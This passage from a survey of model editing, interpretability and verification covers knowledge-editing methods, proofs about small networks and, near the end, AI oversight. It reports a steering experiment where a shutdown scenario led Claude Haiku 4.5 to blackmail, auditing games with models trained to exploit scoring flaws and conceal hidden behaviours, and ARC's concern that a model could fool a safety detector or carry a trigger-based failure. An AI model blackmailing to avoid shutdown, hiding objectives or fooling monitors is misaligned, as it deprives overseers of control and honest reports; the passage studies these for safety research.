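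Park and colleagues' method, SUIT, tries to remove the overlap. Many keys share a large common part, perhaps because all the subjects are names. For example, two subjects might have the keys (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). If C is the identity, a ROME edit to the first also applies 90% of its change to the second. SUIT estimates the shared part from 10,000 subjects and removes it before calculating the update. In this example, that leaves (0, 1, 0) for the first subject, which doesn't overlap with the second subject's key. The edit still works in full for the first subject, because its complete key contains (0, 1, 0).

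SUIT also limits the change in value to two directions, one mainly for promoting the new answer and one mainly for suppressing the old one. The table shows results after 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Park and colleagues used a stricter test than Meng and colleagues because the model had to produce the answer itself. They also counted only facts that the model answered correctly before editing.

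| Model | New answer given, AlphaEdit | New answer given, SUIT | Neighbouring facts kept, AlphaEdit | Neighbouring facts kept, SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 99.7% | 31.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-J | 98.3% | 99.2% | 49.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1% | 99.2% | 43.4% | 72.3% |

This is a large improvement in locality, and it supports the idea that overlapping keys cause much of the damage. In Llama, 81% of the effect of AlphaEdit's update on neighbouring facts came through the shared part of their keys, compared with 2% for SUIT. But SUIT still loses about a quarter to a third of the neighbouring facts. It also calculates the key at the end of the subject's name, so the edit itself can't take account of a "not" that comes after the name.

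### Ripple effects

Some related facts should change with an edit, so locality alone would leave a model contradicting itself. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on 839 edits from RippleEdits. This benchmark has three measures for facts that should change, including logical consequences of the edit, and two for facts that should stay the same. The table gives the lowest and highest of these scores for Llama-3-8B. SAKE is another recent method, and JNO is Huang and colleagues' own.

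| Method | Edited fact | Facts that should change | Facts that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 37.3–58.2% | 36.1% |
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 38.9–61.1% | 37.6–43.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 43.2–62.6% | 41.4–55.7% |
| SAKE | 99.1% | 49.3–66.4% | 49.7–58.7% |
| SUIT | 98.7% | 48.4–68.5% | 47.6–58.2% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 58.2–73.3% | 63.8–72.4% |

All the methods changed the edited fact almost every time, but most did much worse on related facts. Even these scores overstate how much editing one fact changes the others, because Huang and colleagues applied every method to the related facts too.

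JNO (Joint Neighborhood Optimization) first uses logical rules to list the facts that should change with the edit and the nearby facts that should stay the same. It then chooses new values for all the changing facts together. One penalty discourages very different values for similar keys, because a single matrix must change a lot to map nearly identical keys to very different values. Another penalty limits the change for any key that overlaps with a protected one. JNO rejects an edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers, which happened for 3.7% of requests. Without this check, its scores fell to 52.5–67.7% for facts that should change and 57.2–66.5% for facts that should stay the same, still mostly better than the other methods' scores.

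JNO gets these gains by treating each consequence as a further edit, so the model does not work out the consequences from the new fact. A person or program has to list them first. That may be practical when a footballer changes clubs and a few related facts change, but a formula or general rule has far too many consequences to list.

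## Editing a rule or a habit

Suppose someone wants to edit a language model so that it treats the geometric mean of two numbers as √(a + b) instead of √(a × b). The model would have to write the new formula, describe it correctly in words and apply it to any pair of numbers. For 16 and 9, its answer should change from 12 to 5. The edit should also change what follows from the formula. The geometric mean of two equal numbers is normally that same number, but under the new rule the geometric mean of 8 and 8 is 4. The edit therefore has to affect cases that the editor never wrote down. So does an edit to a habit, such as relying on an irrelevant cue, since a habit can affect almost any input.

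### One altered photograph

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, changed a rule in an image classifier that often misidentified vehicles on snowy roads. They copied a photograph of a police van, replaced the road in the copy with snow, and ran both images through the network. At a chosen layer, they used the inputs for the snowy patches as keys and the outputs for the matching road patches in the original as values. They then updated the layer's weights, with a method like the one ROME later used on language models, so that the snow keys produced the road values.

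After the edit, the network made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, not just police vans. Fine-tuning on the same altered photograph did not help. The edit slightly reduced accuracy on the 246 standard test images that contained snow, from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images.

They also edited CLIP, a network that matches images to text. CLIP can mistake a household object for an iPod if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on it. They edited the network so that patches showing the word gave the same value as a blank patch, which fixed every such error in their tests. Fine-tuning several layers also fixed many of the errors, but the fine-tuned network associated the word with the object in the training picture, did worse on real iPods, or both.

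In larger tests with three altered images from one class, editing often cut errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors on those classes than it fixed. The edits relied on more data than those three images, because Santurkar and colleagues used a separate set of altered images to choose the layer and other settings. They did the same for fine-tuning, so the comparison seems fair.

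The edit worked for other vehicles because they also appear on snowy roads, and later layers use whatever signal the edited layer passes on. Someone still had to know that snow was the problem. The same edit could be a mistake for classes that depend on snow.

### Formula, wording and worked example

A mathematical rule may not pass through a single point like this in a language model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, using RuleEdit-200, a set of 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule has a false replacement, given as a formula, a description and an instance. For the geometric mean, these are "G = √(a + b)", "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers" and "√(16 + 9) = 5".

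They ran causal tracing on each form separately. In GPT-J, restoring the original state at the last token of the rule's name helped most in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13–15 for instances. The order was the same in three other models, although the peaks in Llama-3-8B were closer together, at layers 7–9 and 15–16.

Wang and colleagues connect the later peak with calculation, but one of their prompts gives reason to doubt this. In "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is", the rule's name comes before the numbers, so the model's state at the end of the name can't contain any calculation with them.

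Their method, DMLE (Distributed Multi-Layer Editing), builds on MEMIT and makes two updates. The first changes early layers and has to suit both the formula and the description. With k for the keys, v for the new values and the subscripts f and d for the two forms, it looks for the matrix W that minimises

Σ‖Wk_f − v_f‖² + Σ‖Wk_d − v_d‖².

The second update does the same for the instance alone, in the middle layers.

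Two of the scores are specific to rules. One measures whether the model applies the edited rule correctly to numbers, and the other measures whether it follows the rule consistently across all three forms. Prompting, which states the new rule in the model's input, was the strongest baseline on both scores in all four models. DMLE beat prompting by an average of 13.91 percentage points on applying the rule and 50.19 points on consistency.

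DMLE did worse in Llama-3-8B than on average. Its lead on applying the rule was only 2.63 points, and it reproduced the edited statements only 54.2% of the time, compared with 95.2% for prompting.

### The right layers, or just more editing?

Most of the gain in consistency has a simpler explanation than tracing. DMLE put all three forms into the same model, while the baselines edited each form independently and Wang and colleagues averaged the results. They also tested versions of DMLE that edit all three forms without using the traced layers. The table compares these on two models.

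| Method | Applies rule, Qwen2-7B | Consistent, Qwen2-7B | Applies rule, Llama-3-8B | Consistent, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form independently | 39.9% | 19.6% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompting, each form independently | 50.6% | 29.1% | 38.6% | 28.0% |
| Three forms, usual layers, separate updates | 50.6% | 82.5% | 35.5% | 42.3% |
| Three forms, usual layers, one joint update | 51.4% | 84.3% | 37.3% | 43.0% |
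| Three forms, traced layers, separate updates | 63.9% | 84.9% | 40.4% | 44.3% |
| DMLE | 64.6% | 87.6% | 41.2% | 45.9% |

Editing all three forms in the usual layers already gives about nine tenths of DMLE's consistency gain over MEMIT. The edit supplies the same forms that the test checks, so this gain is unsurprising and doesn't show that the model has connected them. A fairer prompting baseline would also have stated all three forms.

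The choice of layers matters more for applying the rule. Moving to the traced layers raised that score by 13.3 points in Qwen2-7B and 4.9 points in Llama-3-8B. But the traced versions use two groups of layers instead of one, so the improvement could come from using the right layers, from editing more of them, or from keeping the instance's update away from the other two. Putting formulas in the middle layers and instances in the early ones would help to separate these explanations, as would using two groups that tracing had not picked out. Wang and colleagues report neither control. This is a serious gap because Hase and colleagues found that tracing barely helps in choosing a layer for a fact.

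### A new pair with the same answer

Because the edit includes a worked instance, a good score on applying the rule means little unless the test uses other numbers. In the geometric mean example, the edit uses 16 and 9 and the test uses 12 and 13, but both pairs add up to 25, so the answer is 5 in both cases. The edited GPT-J wrote "sqrt(12 + 13) = sqrt(25) = 5". Its use of the new numbers is some evidence that it was applying the formula, but it could have copied the final answer from the edit. A pair such as 20 and 16, whose answer is 6, would have been a better test.

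In a second, seemingly more convincing example, Wang and colleagues edited a model to replace the law of refraction, n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂, with n₁ − sin θ₁ = n₂ − sin θ₂. Given n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 1.2, the edited model answered sin θ₂ = 0.2, which is correct under the new rule; the real law gives 0.625. But it gave a wrong formula in response to a rephrased question about the law.

The unedited model also struggled with the original rule. GPT-J could describe the rule, but when asked for the geometric mean of 12 and 13, it multiplied them to get 156 and never took the square root. Editing such a model may change what it writes about geometric means even if it has no working procedure to replace.

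Editing also damaged related rules. After the geometric mean edit, GPT-J began its answer to a question about the arithmetic mean with "The geometric mean of a and b is". DMLE's locality scores ranged from 34.4% to 52.1% across the four models, a little better than MEMIT's but still low.

A stricter test is to edit only the general rule and then ask the model about specific cases. *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does this with legal, medical and historical rules. For example, an edit might set the penalty for drivers whose breath alcohol is between 0.20% and 0.80%, and the model would then be asked about a driver at 0.56%. After 100 such edits to LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE, a method that stores edits outside the model's weights, scored 94.0% on the rules as written, 4.4% on rephrased rules and 2.2% on the cases.

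Zhou and colleagues' own method, RTE, also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It turns each rule into a set of vectors, selects the relevant ones for each question and feeds them into the model's attention layers. They trained it on other rules paired with cases, but at test time it receives only the new rules. They report that it improves on the best earlier method by 28.1% on cases. RTE is closer to a learned form of prompting than to editing a rule inside the network.

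### Testing what follows from an edit

Logical rules can also generate the tests. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted rules from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, and had a language model write questions based on them. Under one rule, if X is married to Y and X is a citizen of Z, then Y has the nationality of Z. If an edit changes Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the edited model should therefore also give her husband's nationality as Australian.

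Moteu Ngoli and colleagues tested GPT-2 models and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the expected answer. Fine-tuning showed the largest gap between edited facts and related ones, scoring 24.58 on edited facts and 0.45 on related ones with GPT-2 large. ROME scored 10.23 and 6.08 with the same model. They conclude that editing methods can insert a fact but often fail to insert what follows from it.

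The evidence for this is weak. ROME never scored above 16.36 even on the edited facts, so most of the edits seem to have failed, and a failed edit can't show whether its consequences would follow. Some of the rules are also false. Spouses often have different nationalities, so it is not a contradiction if Hobson's husband remains British after the edit.

Other questions, such as one about Carl Sagan's occupation, don't seem to depend on an edit, so a model could answer them even if its edits had failed. This may explain why a third method, Knowledge Neurons, scored only 1.34 on edited facts but 14.26 on related ones. Scores for the unedited models would help settle this, but the paper does not include them.

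Much like JNO, *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses logical rules to generate linked edits rather than tests. In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues edited the definitions of concepts and found that models still reasoned poorly about related concepts.

### Removing an irrelevant cue

Deleting a habit may be easier than replacing a rule, because nobody has to specify the new behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

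Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. **Find the features that matter.** Estimate how setting each sparse autoencoder feature to zero would change the classifier's error, and keep those with large effects. The estimate multiplies a feature's activation by the error's sensitivity to it, which avoids a separate run for every feature.
2. **Read them.** A person labels each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
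3. **Remove the irrelevant ones.** Set those features to zero.
4. **Retrain, if necessary.** Train the classifier further on the same biased data, with the features still removed.

The first step found 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

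| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained on biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing features with SHIFT and then retraining did about as well as training on balanced data, so SHIFT is most useful when balanced data isn't available. It requires a person who can recognise the irrelevant cue. Here the cue was gender, which is easy to spot, and Marks and colleagues knew it was there.

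The comparison with neurons is less decisive than it looks. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons, so they used the balanced data to pick the 55 that contributed most to detecting gender. Removing 55 neurons is probably a smaller change than removing 55 features. On a grammar task in the same paper, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. More recent work has also found neurons much easier to interpret than Marks and colleagues did.

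SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, now includes a version of this experiment, and *Aligned Training* (2026) uses that version to compare training methods. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses features to edit facts instead, and reports that models kept their general abilities after 3,000 sequential edits.

### Which feature to change

A feature's label is not always enough to predict the effect of removing it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in a language model that both respond to the word "green" and make green-related words more likely. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

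The two features had different effects because they influenced different later features. The effective one influenced features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other influenced features for web colour codes, which suggested that it should matter when a prompt asks for such a code. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

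To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to change the answer. On their scale, 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank |
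|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Text, and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text, and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature from an average position of about 2.8 to about 2.4. The gain is modest and comes from only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

The researchers also looked at several features related to desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. They tested the features in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that the person planning to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Strengthening that one feature, but not any of the others, made the model resort to blackmail.

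These experiments are stronger evidence that later connections help to identify causes. They are weaker evidence that steering is a good way to change behaviour, because they don't compare it with prompting or retraining. An instruction to answer "red" would presumably also change the answer about grass, without the need to find a feature. Simple baselines also beat sparse autoencoders on AxBench.

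### Letting people rewrite the rules

All these methods need someone who understands the network's internals or has a tool for interpreting them. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets ordinary users edit an explanation. Its system, CoExplain, fits a decision tree to a network's outputs and shows it as a flowchart. Users can change the tests, their thresholds or their order.

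CoExplain turns the edited tree into a new network. Each test becomes a pair of units, one for "true" and one for "false". Later units combine these with the "and" and "or" of Łukasiewicz logic, so the network has the same structure as the tree. If users ask for automatic improvements, the system trains the network on data, changing either just the thresholds or all the weights. If all the weights can change, a penalty keeps the result close to the user's tree.

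Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They trained the original network on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule from another part, so that they would have reason to disagree with the network. One group could only read the tree, another could edit it, and a third could edit it with automatic improvements.

| Group | Accuracy on the network's original data | Accuracy on the guideline data |
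|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edit | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edit with improvements | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Editing brought the network closer to the guideline data but made it worse on the data it was trained on. Automatic improvements recovered about half of that loss and cut the average editing time from 7.2 minutes to 3.4. The gain on the guideline data is partly due to the study design, because participants had seen the guideline rule and could copy it. None of the groups tested the obvious alternative of retraining the original network on the guideline data.

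People who edited the tree also became better at predicting the network's answers. With the tree in view, participants correctly predicted its answers on heart disease 74.4% of the time if they could only read the tree, 92.8% if they edited it, and 93.9% if they also had automatic improvements. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

This approach builds a new network from the edited rules, so it does not need to find a rule inside an existing network. The tasks had only four or five named inputs, such as "age" or "cholesterol", and the trees matched the networks on about 97% of cases. A language model has no short list of named inputs from which to build such a tree.

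## Proving what a network will do from a description of it

CoExplain's decision trees matched their networks closely enough for many explanations, but rare failures were still possible. If a failure would be serious, people may want proof that the network cannot produce it, and testing more cases does not provide such proof.

Suppose a network passes 100,000 tests on inputs drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If its failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^100,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A network that fails once in 10 million uses would pass all 100,000 tests 99% of the time, but it would fail about 100 times in a billion uses. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, testers would need about 30 million tests without a failure. Even then, the bound would not hold against an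 attacker who searches for inputs that make the network fail. Searching for counterexamples, as Weiss and colleagues did with their state machines, can confirm an error but cannot prove that there are none.

### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

Running a network on every possible input proves what it will do, as with the eight cases of the three-input unit. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how much of this work researchers can avoid if they know how the network operates. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. This task has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to run them all for comparison.

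Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP, and they all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 21 and 20 and the others are much smaller, 21 gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets about 23%.

Each proof combines a calculation, which produces a number b from the network's weights, with an argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation is a good measure of the proof's length. If the proof leaves part of the network undescribed, the calculation must treat that part as lowering accuracy as much as possible. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

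| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs only | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full description | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full description, without the averaging trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input (7, 30, 12, 9), the proof checks simpler inputs that keep the largest number, 30, and the last number, 9, and use only one other number, such as (7, 30, 7, 9) and (12, 30, 12, 9). If the network gets all of these right in every order, it must also get the original right. This takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running every input. However, a guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows about 790,000 wrong answers, while the average network gives only about 13,000.

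The third proof saves more work by bounding different parts of the network separately, but this can combine worst cases that never occur together. For example, suppose two parts contribute to the right answer's lead. In one situation, the first part contributes 0 and the second contributes between 9 and 11. In another, the first contributes 10 and the second between −1 and 1. The lead is always at least 9, but adding the lowest value of each part gives a bound of −1, which doesn't rule out a wrong answer. The averaging trick moves the second part's average in each situation, 10 or 0, into the first part. The lowest values are then 10 and −1, so the bound is 9. This trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

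For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was generally better for networks that fitted the description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, because they measure its accuracy and simplicity. But a poor guarantee may also come from a clumsy proof, such as the one without the averaging trick.

### How small errors ruin a guarantee

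The attention scores in these transformers come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a much simpler matrix with only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guaranteed accuracy trivial.

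The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general formula. If a layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from describing this layer.

Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. The limit on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. It reaches 1.27 after seven layers and 40.95 after twelve. If an error of 1 is enough to change the answer, the proof is useless from the seventh layer on. The real errors may mostly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this without an explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

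The 2026 paper also tries to automate the proofs, which researchers had previously written by hand for each model and task. It uses a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with a single set of features. A general procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has a crosscoder. So far, the errors are too large to guarantee anything about a whole model, even a small one that writes children's stories, although the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer.

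Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so the paper trains crosscoders to avoid this overlap. When only the strongest feature at each neuron was kept, one of these crosscoders retained 63% of its full performance, while an ordinary one retained 10%. Reducing the overlap should make proofs easier, but it has not yet produced one for the whole model.

### Rules that a verifier has checked

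Another approach is to prove a narrower claim with a verifier, a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a definition of a forbidden output. The verifier tries to prove that no input in the set produces that output, or to find one that does, but it may run out of time before doing either.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns rules from data and passes them to a verifier. Prophecy runs a network on training examples and records whether each neuron in a late layer is on or off, or its exact value. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these records. Each path through the tree gives a possible rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the answer is 2". The verifier looks for an input that fits the rule but gets a different answer.

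They demonstrated this on a network that reads handwritten digits and ends with a layer of 32 neurons and a layer of 10. The tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The proof covers only inputs in which each pixel stays within the range it had in the training images that fitted the rule, and the layer's neurons stay within similar limits.

This rule also explains very little, because it is close to stating that the network answers 5. It applies to the 10-neuron layer, which seems to hold the network's final scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the score for every other digit except 9 to be at most 1,778.3, so only 9 could still score higher than 5.

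A rule for the digit 2 used the 32-neuron layer, so it reveals more about how the network decides. In 20 minutes, the tool proved that the network never answers with a digit from 4 to 9 for inputs that fit this rule, within similar limits, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The rule applied to only about 18% of the held-out images of 2s.

When a proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the set of inputs and tries again. It may end up proving only that the network gives the right answer on a single training image, which was already known. Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, the image-and-text network that Santurkar and colleagues edited, but tested them on images instead of proving them. One rule for predicting CLIP's mistakes was right every time on the training images but only 36% of the time on new ones.

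A verifier can check circuits too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) joined a small image network and a proposed circuit so that both received the same input. The verifier then tried to prove that their outputs stayed close throughout a small region around each chosen image. Among circuits that had passed ordinary tests on sampled images, only 9.5% to 46.5% met this standard, depending on the dataset. When the researchers built circuits by removing a part of the network only if the verifier approved, every circuit met it. These circuits were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, while the ordinary ones took less than a second.

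Language models are much harder to verify. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked how closely sparse autoencoders and transcoders match GPT-2 when words are swapped for synonyms. At each layer, they drew a region around the activations that such sentences produce and calculated an upper limit on the gap between the model and its replacement anywhere in that region. This limit grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger gaps there, so the growth was not just due to a weakness of the verifier.

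Retraining one autoencoder to do well on this test cut the limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when words were swapped for synonyms. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

To prove something about the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that everything one layer can produce falls inside the region they checked for the next. Their regions are still too small for this. They also warn that an accurate autoencoder may have no feature for something unsafe, in which case a person reading its features would miss it.

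### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

People usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to show how a search for a small circuit can go wrong. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of its six parts output 1.

| Part | Gives |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
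| 6 | always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂. Part 1 alone is therefore a correct circuit. But a search that removes one part at a time may get stuck with parts 1, 2 and 3, because removing any one of them changes the output, although removing 2 and 3 together does not. Parts 2 and 4 also form a correct circuit, and neither part can be removed from it, but it is twice as large as necessary.

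No efficient method is likely to avoid such traps in every network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the problem of finding a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that reproduces an MLP's output by itself. If the circuit has to match the output on only one input, the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed circuit is quick to check, but no known algorithm can find one efficiently in every case. If it has to match on all inputs, the problem is in a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out every counterexample. The problem remains hard even if the network has few layers or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

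A weaker goal, finding a working circuit with at least one neuron it needs, is easy to reach. Suppose we list a network's neurons and remove them in order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so at some point removing one neuron breaks it. A search that repeatedly halves the list can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The neurons left just before that removal form a working circuit, but many of them may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods often find circuits of this kind, which would help explain why those circuits include superfluous parts.

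These results concern the worst case, so trained networks could be easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. A proof also does not need the smallest circuit. It can use any description with a proven limit on how far the network can depart from it, but proving that limit brings back the problem of growing errors.

### Estimating without proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which created the AlgoZoo collection of small networks, wants to calculate how often a network will fail without proving that the answer is correct. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating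 each condition's probability separately would take about 3 million in total.

The saving depends on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. ARC gives an example of this mistake. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each independently true half the time. The statements "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are then each true a quarter of the time, and multiplying gives a probability of 1/16 that both are true. The correct probability is 1/8, because the statements share x₂.

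ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation should be roughly no longer than the list of the network's weights. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure. If it runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it can count those 100 results but can't assume that other inputs will give the same result. ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as large and unreadable as the network.

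The results so far are for simple cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates the average output of an untrained MLP without running it, and more accurately than sampling when the layers are wide. The error is small on average over random choices of weights, so it could still be large for a particular network, and training makes weights far from random. For trained networks, ARC reported only partial progress on two-layer MLPs in which only the second layer was trained. ARC's wider plan is to use such explanations to detect and correct misaligned behaviour, which its executive director calls "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

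### What no proof supplies

All these methods need someone to define what counts as a failure. Gross and colleagues can prove theorems about any aspect of a network's performance that has a formal definition. Success at picking the largest of four numbers can be defined in one line, but nobody has a comparable definition of "harmful" or "honest". Whether a paragraph of chemistry is harmful depends partly on who reads it and what else they know.

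One substitute is a second AI system that classifies outputs as catastrophic or safe. A proof or estimate would then be about the detector's classifications, not whether harm occurs. ARC accepts that a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it. To address this, ARC proposes explaining why the detector normally classifies outputs as safe, then flagging any output classified as safe for an unusual reason. That would require explaining much larger networks than ARC can handle today.

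Someone must also specify the inputs. The guarantees for the number-picking transformers treat all 16.8 million inputs as equally likely. According to Gross and colleagues, the networks' copying mechanism is not reliable for numbers up to about 6. Only 2,401 inputs, about one in 7,000, consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so errors on them hardly affect the average. A guarantee of 99.9% accuracy would therefore be almost worthless to a user who only compares small numbers, even though it would be true.

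For a language model, nobody can list the inputs or state how likely each one is. Ladner and Althoff's regions cover particular sentences with words replaced by synonyms, and leave out most of the ways a person could rephrase a request. Testers may also be unable to produce some dangerous inputs. ARC's example is a model that behaves catastrophically only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Testers who can't factorise the number can't write that prompt, so a guarantee that covers only the prompts they can write would miss it.

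## Using descriptions to oversee AI systems

People who oversee AI systems usually have to decide without proof whether to release a model, what to do after it misbehaves, and whether a fix has worked. Descriptions of latent rules could help with all of these decisions, but some need better descriptions than others. To find an unwanted rule, an overseer only needs a promising description, because further tests can confirm it. Explaining an incident requires finding the cause of one particular action. Confirming a repair requires showing that the rule is gone and not just harder to detect. Certifying a model requires showing that it has no dangerous rule anywhere.

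### Searching for a planted behaviour

Researchers use auditing games to study how to find unwanted rules. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and other people try to work out what is wrong with it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

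The game showed that people can find a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence that the tools helped them. A team that used a tool productively might have succeeded without it, and four teams are too few to separate the tools' effect from the teams' skill. A team also can't repeat the search with different tools once it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent, which can start each audit afresh. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing it. They then used milder or stronger training to stop the model from admitting the behaviour. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses, and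 the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second language model to write many varied prompts, and none of them uses the audited model's internals. The prompts can bring out information that the audited model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

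The internal tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the milder training against admitting it. On these models, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering, which changes the model's activations in a direction meant to make its answers more honest, scored about 11 points below chat, so the other four averaged about 51%. Having the model continue many texts reached 86.6% on the same models. On models with the stronger training, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

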